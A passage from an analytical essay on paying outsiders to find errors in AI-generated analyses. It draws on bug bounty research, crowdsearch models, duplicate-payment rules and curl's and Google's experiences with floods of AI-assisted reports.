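Even the average payment is an unreliable measure of the rewards on offer. It rose by 76% in the two comparison programmes, where Google had not changed the posted rewards, presumably because finders happened to report more valuable bugs. Finders therefore influence both of the quantities used to calculate the elasticities.

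### Most other companies see a small response

HackerOne runs bug bounties for many client companies, so its records cover a much wider range of rewards. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of its programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. For the typical programme, which received four valid reports a month, they estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to the reward was between 0.1 and 0.2. In their main model, doubling the average reward goes with about half an extra report a month.

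Sridhar and Ng counted all valid reports together, and their result is close to the Google study's elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs. The Google study's elasticity of 7.24 was for the top tier only. HackerOne's clients may also have received more serious bugs when they paid more, but a count of reports wouldn't show it.

Sridhar and Ng think their estimate of the reward's effect is probably too low because they couldn't control for severity. Serious bugs earn more and are rarer, so a month with two serious bugs has a high average reward and a low count, while a month with ten trivial bugs has the opposite. This makes generous rewards look less effective than they are. Sridhar and Ng's methods for separating cause from effect don't solve this problem, because they applied them to the number of new programmes and the time companies took to fix bugs, not to the reward.

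A larger reward may also attract different people. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners, who want experience and a reputation, care little about the reward, while the best hackers have other offers and care a lot. Raising a reward from $367, the median in the data, to $700 is unlikely to attract someone who can earn $50,000 from Google. Google was the only large company known to have raised its rewards in the second half of 2024, so some of its gain may have come from its rivals. If every publisher of AI-generated analyses doubled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did.

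A company's fame and size made almost no difference to how many reports it received on HackerOne. A programme in the top quarter for Twitter followers received only about 0.09 more reports a month than one in the bottom quarter. By contrast, Donald Knuth can't keep up with his readers' corrections, while nobody took up Garrett Lisi's offer for years. Fame probably matters less on HackerOne because the platform supplies the audience. A little-known organiser might gain more by listing its bounty where finders already look than by doubling the reward.

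### Paying people to find typos

All of that evidence comes from software. In the nearest experiment on written text, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words. Each article contained 20 typos the researchers had inserted. Everyone was due 50 cents, and the researchers offered some workers, chosen at random, an extra $1 for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found.

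The offer led workers to find 1.3 more typos on average. The increase is small for a chance to triple their pay, but the researchers assigned the offers at random, so the bonus almost certainly caused it. Giving workers the extra dollar unconditionally raised the average by the same amount. Ho and colleagues suspect people worked harder because they feared losing the larger payment if their work was poor. When the researchers promised to pay anyone who found a single typo, workers without a performance bonus found 1.3 to 1.5 fewer. This suggests a fixed fee for checking a report can encourage careful work, provided the reviewer believes somebody will look at the result.

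The size of the bonus mattered mainly at the low end. Very small bonuses had little or no effect, and differences among large ones were hard to detect. Ho and colleagues use this pattern to explain why earlier experiments disagreed. One offered only a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents, while another compared bonuses that were all at least four times the base pay.

They also found that bonuses helped only with tasks where people who spent more time did better. Looking up 200 references is that kind of task. Recognising that a law professor never wrote a certain book depends less on time. Chris Rudge did it at a glance, and most people couldn't have done it in an afternoon. A larger reward helps find errors like that only if it attracts new people who already have the knowledge.

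### How a crowd decides whether to search

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a large crowd that can look for several errors at once. Each person first decides whether to search. Searching has a fixed cost, mostly time, which differs from person to person. Someone who searches notices each error with probability $q$, the error's findability. If several people find the same error, the reward goes to one of them at random.

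Each person searches if their expected winnings exceed their cost. As more people search, each has a smaller chance of being paid for any given error, so people keep joining until the next person would expect to lose money. In a very large crowd, plenty of people have costs close to the lowest cost, $c$, and competition drives out everybody else.

Suppose $n$ people could search and $k$ of them are expected to do so. Each has a chance $k/n$ of searching and then a chance $q$ of noticing a particular error, so the chance that everyone misses it is $(1-qk/n)^n$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $e^{-qk}$. Coverage of that error, meaning the chance that somebody finds it, is therefore

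$$1-e^{-qk}.$$

If every error earns a reward $v$, the organiser expects to pay $v$ times the sum of these chances. The finders share that money and must on average earn back their costs, so

$$kc=v\sum_i\left(1-e^{-q_i k}\right),$$

where the sum covers all the errors in the document. The left side is what the crowd spends on searching, and the right side is what the organiser pays out.

Here is a hypothetical example with invented numbers. An analysis contains 100 errors, of which 60 are easy to find ($q=0.5$) and 40 are hard ($q=0.05$). The lowest cost of a search is $400, or a day's work at $50 an hour. Solving the equation for different rewards gives:

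| Reward per error | Expected finders | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | Total paid | Cost of each extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | 5 | 55 | 9 | $2,000 | |
| $94 | 20 | 60 | 25 | $8,000 | $280 |
| $132 | 30 | 60 | 31 | $12,000 | $690 |
| $192 | 46 | 60 | 36 | $18,400 | $1,300 |

A reward of about $31 attracts five finders, who find 92% of the easy errors but only 22% of the hard ones. Raising it to about $192 attracts 46 finders and increases the total from 64 errors to 96. The 32 extra errors cost $16,400, or about $510 each. That is more than the posted $192 because the organiser also pays the higher reward for errors it could have had for $31, including 55 easy ones.

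The last few errors cost the most to find. When 46 people are already searching, one more would find only about 0.2 new errors for $400, or about $2,000 per error. If an error is worth $500 to the organiser, it should stop at about 18 finders, when one more would find 0.8 new errors, worth the $400 that the search costs. A reward of about $88 attracts 18 finders, so the best reward can be far below the value of an error, at least when the document has plenty of easy errors to attract people. This calculation ignores the cost of triage, which would make the best reward lower still.

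The example also produces a low overall elasticity of 0.1, since a sixfold increase in the reward raises the number of errors found by only 50%. The elasticity is 0.6 for hard errors and 0.02 for easy ones. Even if finders care only about money, the overall response can be small because there are few easy errors left to find. A low elasticity alone therefore doesn't prove that hackers are motivated more by reputation, experience or altruism than by money. Sridhar and Ng took theirs as evidence that they are, and they may well be right.

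### When nobody comes

A report with few errors is a harder case. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, studied a crowd that is looking for a single object, such as one bug. The first person to consider searching faces no competition and wins $v$ with probability $q$, so nobody will search unless

$$vq>c.$$

If searching costs $400, someone will look for a single easy error only if the reward is more than $800, and for a single hard error only if it is more than $8,000. In the document with 100 errors, the first finder expects to notice 32 of them, so any reward above $12.50 per error will attract someone. An organiser can't tell which case applies without knowing how many errors there are. If nobody claims a reward of $100 per error, the report could be perfect or could contain one serious, well-hidden mistake.

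Rewards for easy errors therefore help to pay for the search for hard ones. Suppose the organiser corrects all 60 easy errors before opening the bounty. A finder would expect to notice only two of the 40 hard errors, and at $192 each they would bring in $384, less than the cost of the search. Nobody would take part, although the same reward attracted 46 people when the easy errors were still there. To get 46 finders, the organiser would have to offer more than $500 per error. The total bill for the same search would still be $18,400, so correcting the easy errors first does no harm, provided the organiser also raises the reward.

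Inviting more people doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is $1,000, the findability is 0.5 and the lowest cost is $250, an unlimited crowd has only about an 80% chance of finding the error. On average, about three people search, and everyone else stays away because of the competition. In some examples in *Crowdsearch*, inviting a third or fourth person slightly lowers the chance of success, because the added competition discourages more searching than the newcomer contributes. This effect matters mainly for errors that are easy to find.

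The size of the reward hardly matters if enough people turn up who would search without pay, because the crowd is then almost certain to find the error. Titotal, who spent a long time critiquing the *AI 2027* forecast, seems to have been one of these people. A small reward might still draw their attention to the document.

### Paying more for important errors

An organiser usually cares more about some errors than others. For a single error worth $W$, *Crowdsearch* gives the reward that leaves the organiser best off with a very large crowd:

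$$v^*=Wc\,\frac{\ln(Wq/c)}{Wq-c}.$$

Suppose a mistake would lead a government to choose the wrong policy, and finding it is worth $10,000 to the organiser. With the same $400 search cost, the best reward is about $2,200 if the error is easy to find, and the chance of finding it is 92%. If the error is hard to find, the best reward is about $8,900, and the chance is only 20%. Offering more would improve that chance, but not by enough to justify the extra money. Hiring a specialist may be a better use of $8,900 when errors are this hard to find.

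In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, when a document contains several errors, any set of rewards that attracts the right number of searchers is equally good. The organiser could put the whole budget on spelling mistakes and do just as well at finding false conclusions. This follows from the assumption that everyone who searches looks for every error, and that their chance of noticing an error doesn't depend on its reward.

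Real finders choose where to look, as Google's did. Consider a finder who can either check citations, at 15 minutes each with a 4% chance that each is bad, or spend three hours tracing a cost estimate through a report, with a 20% chance of finding a mistake. At $100 for any error, checking citations earns about $16 an hour and tracing the estimate earns less than $7, so the finder will check all the citations first. Tracing the estimate pays better only if the reward for a calculation error rises above $240. MiroMind's flat $100 therefore encourages people to look for bad references, while Ruben Arslan's scale, which pays most for errors that change a conclusion, gives them a reason to try harder checks.

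*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of bounties for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Chrome usually paid small rewards but occasionally very large ones, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome paid 501 rewards totaling about $580,000, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox paid 190 totaling about $570,000, or roughly $3,000 each. Chrome's rewards look like much better value, perhaps because the chance of a large reward attracted people who then reported smaller bugs as well. But Firefox had far more critical flaws, which the researchers attributed to its architecture, so Mozilla may have been paying more for more serious bugs.

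Paying more for serious errors can also draw attention away from other errors. When Google's finders moved towards the most sensitive systems, they reported fewer bugs in ordinary applications. In a long analysis, a much higher reward for errors that change the main conclusion could likewise leave the middle chapters unchecked, and a wrong figure there may cause a wrong conclusion later. Basing the reward for finding such a figure on the conclusion it affects would reduce this problem. However, a finder who has only the text often can't tell how much depends on a figure, and so can't tell what the reward will be. An organiser could help by publishing a list of the figures and arguments that each conclusion relies on, with the reward for finding an error in each.

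### Interest fades

Bounty programmes usually turn up the most bugs soon after they open. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. After an initial burst, the typical number of bugs found each week fell roughly in proportion to $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme finds about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many in the last week of its first year. Some programmes didn't follow this curve. The weekly number stayed almost constant for Twitter and peaked months after launch for VKontakte, a Russian social network.

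This is partly because each finder runs out of bugs to find. Companies paid more for later bugs, but the odds of finding another fell faster than the rewards rose. Maillart and colleagues estimate that a person's expected payoff from staying with one programme shrinks to about a third by the tenth bug. Someone who moves between programmes does much better, because each new one has fresh, easy bugs. They therefore advise organisers to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well.

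They also found that programmes with twice as many finders had slightly more than twice as many bugs. This compares different programmes, and software with many bugs attracts many finders, so it doesn't show what would happen if one organiser doubled its crowd. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the crowd model, in which each extra finder adds less than the one before.

Sridhar and Ng used a larger set of programmes and confirmed that finds decline as a programme ages. Programmes in the oldest quarter received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those in the youngest quarter, a large difference given that the median was four. Maillart and colleagues found that each new programme reduced the reports going to existing ones, but Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. They point out that companies may be more likely to launch a bounty when existing ones are doing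 well, which would distort the earlier estimate. HackerOne was also recruiting new hackers during those years, so there may have been enough for both new and existing programmes. Nobody knows whether enough people would be willing to check pension forecasts.

The decline would probably be steeper for a published report, because programmers keep adding new bugs to a product as they add code, whereas a report stays the same until somebody revises it. In the example with 100 errors, four hard errors remain unfound at the $192 reward. A new finder would expect to notice only 0.2 of them, so the organiser would have to offer more than $2,000 per error to attract one more person. Something similar may have happened at Google, where finds of top-tier bugs tapered off later in 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that bugs may have become harder to find after so many were found in late 2024, though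 AI tools and new rival bounties make 2025 hard to interpret.

Maillart and colleagues recommend concentrating publicity and temporary reward increases on major updates, when there is something new to find. For an AI-generated analysis, that means the first weeks after publication and again after any substantial correction, since corrections can introduce new mistakes, as Deloitte's did. Between these periods, a modest standing reward costs nothing unless someone claims it, but there may be no one still looking for errors.

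## Who should be paid when several people report the same error?

As more people search an analysis, a larger share of their correct reports are duplicates. In the example with 100 errors, each finder notices 32 of them on average, however many other people are searching. Five finders file about 160 correct reports covering 64 errors, so 60% of the reports are duplicates. Forty-six finders file about 1,470 correct reports covering 96 errors, so 93% are duplicates. Those 46 finders report each easy error about 23 times and each hard one about twice.

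Audit contests also pay outsiders to find flaws, in this case in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. A project publishes its code, sets a prize pool and lets anyone look for flaws for a couple of weeks. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) covers about three years of contests on Code4rena, the platform that introduced them. Over that time, the number of people with a credited finding in each contest almost doubled, but the smallest group that could have found every significant flaw stayed about the same size. Paying the others wasn't necessarily a waste, because nobody can identify that group in advance.

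### Four ways to pay

An organiser can pay only the first person to report an error, draw a winner at random, split the reward, or pay everyone in full. The first three rules differ in who gets the money and what people do to get it. But if all finders are equally fast, these rules pay each finder the same on average, because each error earns one reward and each of its $m$ finders can expect $1/m$ of it. With 46 finders and a reward of $192 per error, all three cost about $18,400, or $400 per finder.

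MiroMind and Knuth pay only the first person to report an error. If the 46 finders read the analysis one after another, each submitting a full list before the next one started, the first would earn about $6,100 for a day's work and the last about $40. Real finders work at overlapping times, but starting early is still a big advantage. This suits someone who can set an AI agent to work as soon as the analysis appears, and discourages a tax lawyer who is free only at weekends. Paying only the first finder gets errors to the organiser quickly, but it also encourages people to send a one-line complaint before anyone else can send a proper proof.

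A random draw among everyone who reports an error within, say, a week removes the race to report first. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has a partial version of this rule. A draw decides the order in which contestants attack each target, and later rounds pay less, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*. Points towards the overall title don't fall as the prize money does, so a contestant drawn late can still win it. Contestants who use a flaw that someone has already shown may also be paid. At the Berlin contest in May 2026, a team from Compass Security earned $20,000 for an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code that partly overlapped with an earlier one, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (2026).

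Under its *Security Bug Bounty Program*, Mozilla splits the reward for a flaw among everyone who reports it within 48 hours of the first person. If one report is better than another, Mozilla splits the amount that the worse one deserves and pays the better reporter extra. Finders therefore have both time and a reason to write a careful report. Mozilla used to pay only the first person to report a Firefox flaw, but in *Firefox’s Bug Bounty in 2019 and into the Future* (2020) it acknowledged that losing by a few hours could be "very frustrating", especially for people running automated tests on the newest builds. It then began splitting rewards, at first with a 72-hour window.

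Splitting a small reward can be a nuisance. Dividing $192 among 23 people means sending 23 payments of about $8, whereas a draw needs only one. But finders would have to trust the draw, so the organiser should run it in public.

Under all three rules, a finder can already expect more for a rare error than for a common one. With 46 finders, someone who notices an easy error can expect about $8, and someone who notices a hard one about $75, although the organiser pays $192 for either.

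Paying everyone removes that difference and the risk that a rival will take the reward. But at $192 per report, 46 finders would cost the organiser about $283,000. The reward could be much lower, since $12.50 per error covers the cost of a search when payment is certain. However, competition would no longer limit the number of finders. A reward of $12 would attract nobody, while $13 would attract everyone whose day is worth less than $416, so the organiser would have to cap the number of participants. A finder could also pass a list of errors to friends, who would each collect the full reward without searching.

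### The formula used in audit contests

Code4rena went further than splitting and made the total smaller for each additional finder. Under its original formula, if $n$ people report the same flaw, each gets a share of

$$\frac{0.9^{\,n-1}}{n}.$$

A sole finder gets 1 share, two finders get 0.45 each, and three get 0.27 each. The contest multiplies these shares by a weight for severity and divides the prize pool in proportion to each person's total. Two other platforms still use the formula, with different severity weights. A serious flaw starts at 10 points in Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* and at 5 in Cyfrin's *How Payouts Work*.

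Code4rena later replaced 0.9 with 0.85. On 13 May 2026 it announced that it would shut down after completing its remaining contests (ThreatCluster, *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*, 2026), so its published rules are probably the last version.

The formula pays much more for rare findings. Code4rena's *Awarding* has an example in which one person finds a serious flaw alone and 19 people report another equally serious one. The sole finder gets about $4,799 of a $5,000 pool, and the other 19 share about $201. In the example with 100 errors and 46 finders, the hard errors would get about 37% of the money if it were split equally between errors, and about 82% under the 0.9 formula.

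A finding can also be rare because nobody else thought it worth reporting. Consensys Diligence points out that unique but unimportant flaws are fairly easy to find. In Code4rena's example, the 19 people who reported the serious flaw split about half a share, so the sole finder of a trivial flaw worth one share would have earned more than all 19 combined. Code4rena avoided this by having each person submit their minor findings in a single document and paying only for the best three documents, from a separate pool. A bounty on an AI-generated analysis would need a similar limit, or people would spend their time looking for trivial errors such as unusual punctuation mistakes.

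In a contest, the money deducted from duplicate reports goes to other findings. An organiser who offered a fixed $100 per error would keep the deduction, saving $10 if two finders of the same error were paid $45 each. The organiser could use the savings to reward good reports, much as Code4rena gave the best report of each flaw a 30% larger share.

### When a second account pays

Code4rena reduced the total for duplicates partly to stop people from reporting the same flaw from several accounts. This works if nobody else has found the flaw, because someone who reports it from two accounts gets 0.45 for each, or 0.90 in all, instead of the 1 they would have earned from one account.

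But if one rival has also found the flaw, a single account earns 0.45 and two accounts earn 0.27 each, or 0.54 together. The cheat gains 20%, and the honest rival's share falls from 0.45 to 0.27. Drastic Watermelon (2025), in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, worked through many such cases. The table compares the rules by the average share of one reward that the finder gets, assuming that everyone is equally fast:

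| Rule | One account, no rival | Two accounts, no rival | One account, one rival | Two accounts, one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random draw or equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Formula with 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Formula with 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Pay everyone | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Reporting the same error from a second account never loses money under an equal split or a draw, but it can under the 0.9 formula. If there is at most one rival, the second account makes money on average only when the chance of a rival is above about 53%. With 0.85 instead of 0.9, that threshold rises to about 73%.

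A still smaller number would remove the temptation. If the formula uses $d$ instead of 0.9 and there are $m$ rivals, a second account pays when

$$d>\frac{m+2}{2(m+1)}.$$

The right-hand side is 0.75 for one rival and falls towards 0.5 as the number of rivals grows. Only a $d$ of 0.5 or less makes a second account unprofitable in every case. At $d = 0.5$, two honest finders would each get a quarter of the reward, which seems harsh on people who did nothing wrong.

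Drastic Watermelon thinks the main obstacle for cheats is that they rarely know how many rivals have found the same flaw. Some contests remove that obstacle by judging reports while people can still submit more. A cheat can file once, learn that two others have reported the same flaw, and then file again from two more accounts. For a 10-point flaw, this raises the cheat's total from 2.7 points to about 3.9. An organiser who splits rewards should therefore keep duplicates secret until new reports can no longer earn a share.

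The organiser should also check that nobody is collecting more than once under different names. Pwn2Own lets each contestant register only once, and Drastic Watermelon notes that extra identity and tax documents are much harder to get than extra email addresses. These checks matter less if the organiser pays only the first finder.

### What counts as the same error

Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, two reports describe the same flaw if they share a root cause, so that a reasonable fix for the cause would remove both problems. A written analysis needs a slightly different rule. If an AI system invents twenty references, the root cause is arguably its tendency to invent references, so twenty people who each found a different one would have to share one reward.

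A workable rule is that two reports describe the same error if the smallest sensible correction that resolves one, applied throughout the document, also resolves the other. Twenty invented references count as twenty errors because each needs its own correction.

Suppose an analysis of a city's buses gives the city's population as 4 million in ten places, when it is 1.4 million. Correcting the number everywhere resolves every report about it, so it counts as one error. A finder who lists all ten places saves the organiser some work, and could get the bonus for the best report.

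One finder reports that an analysis uses the wrong population, and another reports that its forecast of passenger numbers is much too high. If redoing the calculation with the correct population fixes the forecast, the two finders have reported the same error. If the new forecast is still too high because the analysis counted some passengers twice, the second finder has found a separate error.

Code4rena's judges score each flaw by the worst consequence that anyone demonstrates. If a finder misses the cause or the worst consequence, the judges can award 75%, 50% or 25% of a full share. In the bus example, a finder who traced the high forecast back to the population figure would get full credit, and one who noticed only the wrong population figure might get half. This gives finders a reason to follow a mistake through the document.

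Sometimes one sentence contains two errors. For example, one finder may show that a cited study doesn't exist, while another shows that the claim it's cited for is false. Correcting either error would leave the other in place. The rule is based on the smallest correction because deleting the whole sentence would resolve both reports, even though they identify different errors.

Two objections to the same inference are harder to classify as one error or two. Suppose the analysis concludes that a new timetable attracted passengers, because passenger numbers rose after it started. One finder objects that petrol prices went up in the same month. Another points out that numbers rose just as much on routes that kept the old timetable. If the organiser withdraws the conclusion, that settles both objections, and the finders share a reward. If it keeps the conclusion but adjusts the estimate for petrol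 prices, the second objection still needs its own correction, and each finder earns a separate reward. The organiser therefore has to draft the correction before deciding how many rewards to pay.

An organiser who pays one reward per error saves money by merging reports, so finders may suspect the organiser of merging too many. In Code4rena's contests, judges decided which reports to merge, and the client and certified participants then had 48 hours to question the results. A bounty organiser could similarly publish each draft correction with the reports it settles, and give finders two days to object before paying anyone.

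### How finders feel about duplicates

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul and colleagues (2023) asked people who look for software flaws what they find difficult. Of 56 people who listed challenges from memory, only four mentioned duplicate reports. But when another 159 people rated 16 challenges, duplicates ranked among the five worst, a little behind unclear rules and well behind slow or missing replies.

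The researchers also interviewed 24 finders. Six blamed duplicates on organisers who took too long to fix known bugs. Four said duplicates were inevitable, and three said they mostly affected people looking for easy bugs. Some finders thought companies used tricks to avoid paying. Adding finders to the original report would cost an organiser almost nothing, and four said it helped when companies did this, even without a reward, because it showed that the earlier report existed.

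The survey may understate the problem because it recruited active finders, so people who had quit over unpaid duplicates were less likely to take part. It also predates the AI tools that made duplicates far more common in 2026.

Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said its security list received five to ten reports a day in early 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said most were correct, but that every day different people using similar tools were now reporting the same bug, which had "never happened before". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl file-transfer project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every security report now involved AI, and that some duplicates matched in more detail than independent writers could have managed. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) also mentions a recent increase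 in duplicates.

When finders report the same errors, more of the other errors can go unfound, in addition to the cost of reading the repeats. If all 46 finders in the example ran the same AI system and it noticed the same 32 errors every time, they would still file about 1,470 correct reports, but 68 errors would remain instead of four. Real systems vary from one run to the next, so they would miss fewer errors than this. The evidence comes mostly from software, though Knuth's readers also sent him mostly repeats once they had language models to help.

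AI also makes it harder to tell cheating from honest duplication. Drastic Watermelon expected judges to notice if several accounts wrote in the same style. But two strangers using the same AI system may now send almost identical reports, and one person can ask it for five versions of a report to send from different accounts. Code4rena rejects all reports that look like direct copies, which could penalize the two strangers and let the person with several accounts go unnoticed.

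Paying only the first person to report an error works badly when many people use the same tool, because those who start it on the same morning may finish minutes apart. Splitting the reward among everyone who reports the error within a day or two of the first report is fairer. Under either rule, running a popular tool on a new analysis would soon earn very little, which should encourage some people to try other methods.

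### Whether to publish the known errors

MiroMind keeps a list of known issues and won't pay for an error already on it, though it recognises people who report it later. Publishing such a list saves people from searching for errors that others have reported. In the example, someone who arrives after 46 finders would spend the day finding errors that almost never earn a reward. With a public list, they could see how much others had found and work on something else.

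Linux's private security list shows what can happen when people can't see what others have already reported. In May 2026 Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Maintainers kept having to explain that they had fixed a bug weeks earlier. In *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, the developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. They still ask people not to publish code that triggers the bug.

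The usual reason for keeping a flaw secret, that attackers could exploit it before anyone fixes it, rarely applies to a mistake in a written analysis. Readers are better off knowing about a wrong figure immediately, even if the organiser needs another month to work out what else depends on it.

Publishing the list of reported errors has some drawbacks. If it goes up while people can still share a reward, anyone can copy an entry and claim to have found the error independently. Independent repeat finds can also help an organiser estimate how many errors remain, and a public list reduces their number. Keeping reports private for the first 48 hours, splitting the rewards, and then publishing the list would avoid the copying and preserve some of the repeats. If someone might act on a serious error during those two days, the organiser should publish a warning at once and close the sharing period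 for that error early, even if a second finder loses money as a result.

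## Who bears the cost of checking the reports?

Splitting rewards limits what an organiser pays for duplicates, but somebody still has to read every report. If each check costs $20, checking the correct reports in the 100-error example costs about $3,200 when five people search and $29,400 when 46 do. That is more than the rewards, which came to $2,000 and $18,400. About $27,500 of the $29,400 is for checking duplicates. Invalid reports, which the example leaves out, would add to the cost.

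The cost of checking reports lowers the number of finders the organiser should want. Each extra finder spends $400 worth of time searching and files about 32 correct reports, which cost another $640 to check. If an error is worth $500 to the organiser, the best number of finders falls from about 18 to seven or eight, and the best reward falls from about $88 to about $42. The smaller group finds about 71 errors instead of 84.

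If recognising a duplicate report costs $2, the bill for 46 finders falls from $29,400 to about $4,700. A form that makes finders mark the exact sentence they object to would do much of the matching.

Checking invalid reports adds to the cost of each error the organiser confirms. At $20 a check, each confirmed error costs about $133 in checking if 15% of reports are valid and $400 if 5% are, both more than a $100 reward.

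### What happened at curl

Daniel Stenberg's file-transfer project, curl, has documented this problem for years. It opened a bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. Donations to the project funded the rewards at first, and a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid them later. The fund paid only for valid reports, while curl's security team spent its own time checking every report.

By about the end of 2023, curl had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 ordinary bugs or something similar, and the other two-thirds were worthless. Stenberg could usually dismiss the bad ones quickly, but AI was starting to make that harder. One morning that December, a neatly written report of a memory error arrived with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, questioned the reporter repeatedly, and closed the report that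 afternoon.

The share of reports that were valid fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop", so most of the invalid reports weren't obviously the work of AI. Three or four of the team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. At a valid rate of 5%, the team therefore spent at least 30 hours per confirmed vulnerability. At $50 an hour, that is $1,500, compared with an average reward of roughly $1,150. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025, twelve reports came in through HackerOne in one week and the team confirmed none of them.

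The rewards ended on 31 January 2026. By then they had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000, as Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He still thought the bounty had made curl better, but wanted to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". The table shows what happened before and after:

| Period | Cash reward | Where people sent reports | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
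|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | 415 in total | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Lower | Too early to say |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

Besides removing the reward, curl moved its reports to GitHub in February, so the last column alone can't establish that cash had attracted the bad reports or that removing it solved the problem. In his weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg said he couldn't tell whether the move explained the drop. GitHub's system turned out to be unsuitable, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and reports then became more frequent than ever.

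AI tools were also improving quickly. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee, who runs triage at HackerOne, says reports across the industry more than doubled after more advanced models came out in February. Many HackerOne programmes pay cash. The number of reports to curl would therefore probably have doubled with or without a reward, and better tools would have raised the share of valid reports by producing fewer false ones.

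Cash can't fully explain curl's bad year in 2025 either. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but HackerOne found that report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

Curl's experience shows that a famous project can get plenty of good reports without paying for them. It offered rewards only in January 2026, but by late November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 87 from nearly seven years of its bounty. People who find a flaw in curl get public credit that helps their careers.

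### Correct reports can also be a burden

The extra good reports added to the work of curl's team. By May it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and in *The pressure* Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on them. The project had no way to pass the work of checking on to anyone else, so it refused all vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

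In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 11% of the reports were valid if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The lower figure is partly due to the team having recently become stricter about what it called a vulnerability.

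Nobody was chasing a reward in that case, or in May, when a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues of varying severity. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability. Capable tools and experts who report everything they notice can therefore produce a low share of valid reports, as can people hoping for easy money.

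An AI checker could likewise return hundreds of true but trivial complaints about a written analysis. The organiser should collect these in a single document, as Code4rena did, and say how serious an error must be to earn a reward.

### Google's pause

Google's bounty programme for flaws in its open-source software, one of those that Wang and colleagues used as a comparison, offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, though it still accepts reports about its software supply chain. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

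Google had tried a milder remedy first. In March it warned about a surge of AI-generated reports (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). It also began to require stronger proof for some tiers of the programme, such as a fix that the project had already accepted (*Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*). The surge continued anyway, at least in the parts of the programme that Google later closed.

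The contrast between Google and curl is weak evidence that cash attracts worse reports. Curl paid nothing, and invented reports practically disappeared there from the spring onward. But about 85% of the reports curl received in the spring weren't confirmed vulnerabilities either, and Google might well have called that a vast majority. Many of curl's unconfirmed reports described real bugs, and Google may have received many of those too.

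Google suggested that finders try its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports. An organiser could likewise pay only for corrections that include the new wording and its source. That would shift work to the finder, but it would exclude people who can see that a cost estimate is wrong but lack the data to correct it.

### When a doubtful report is worth sending

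Suppose a finder thinks a report has probability $p$ of being right. Sending it costs $s$ in time, a correct report earns $v$, and the finder forfeits a deposit $d$ if the organiser rejects it. The finder gains on average by sending it when $pv-(1-p)d>s$, or

$$p>\frac{s+d}{v+d}.$$

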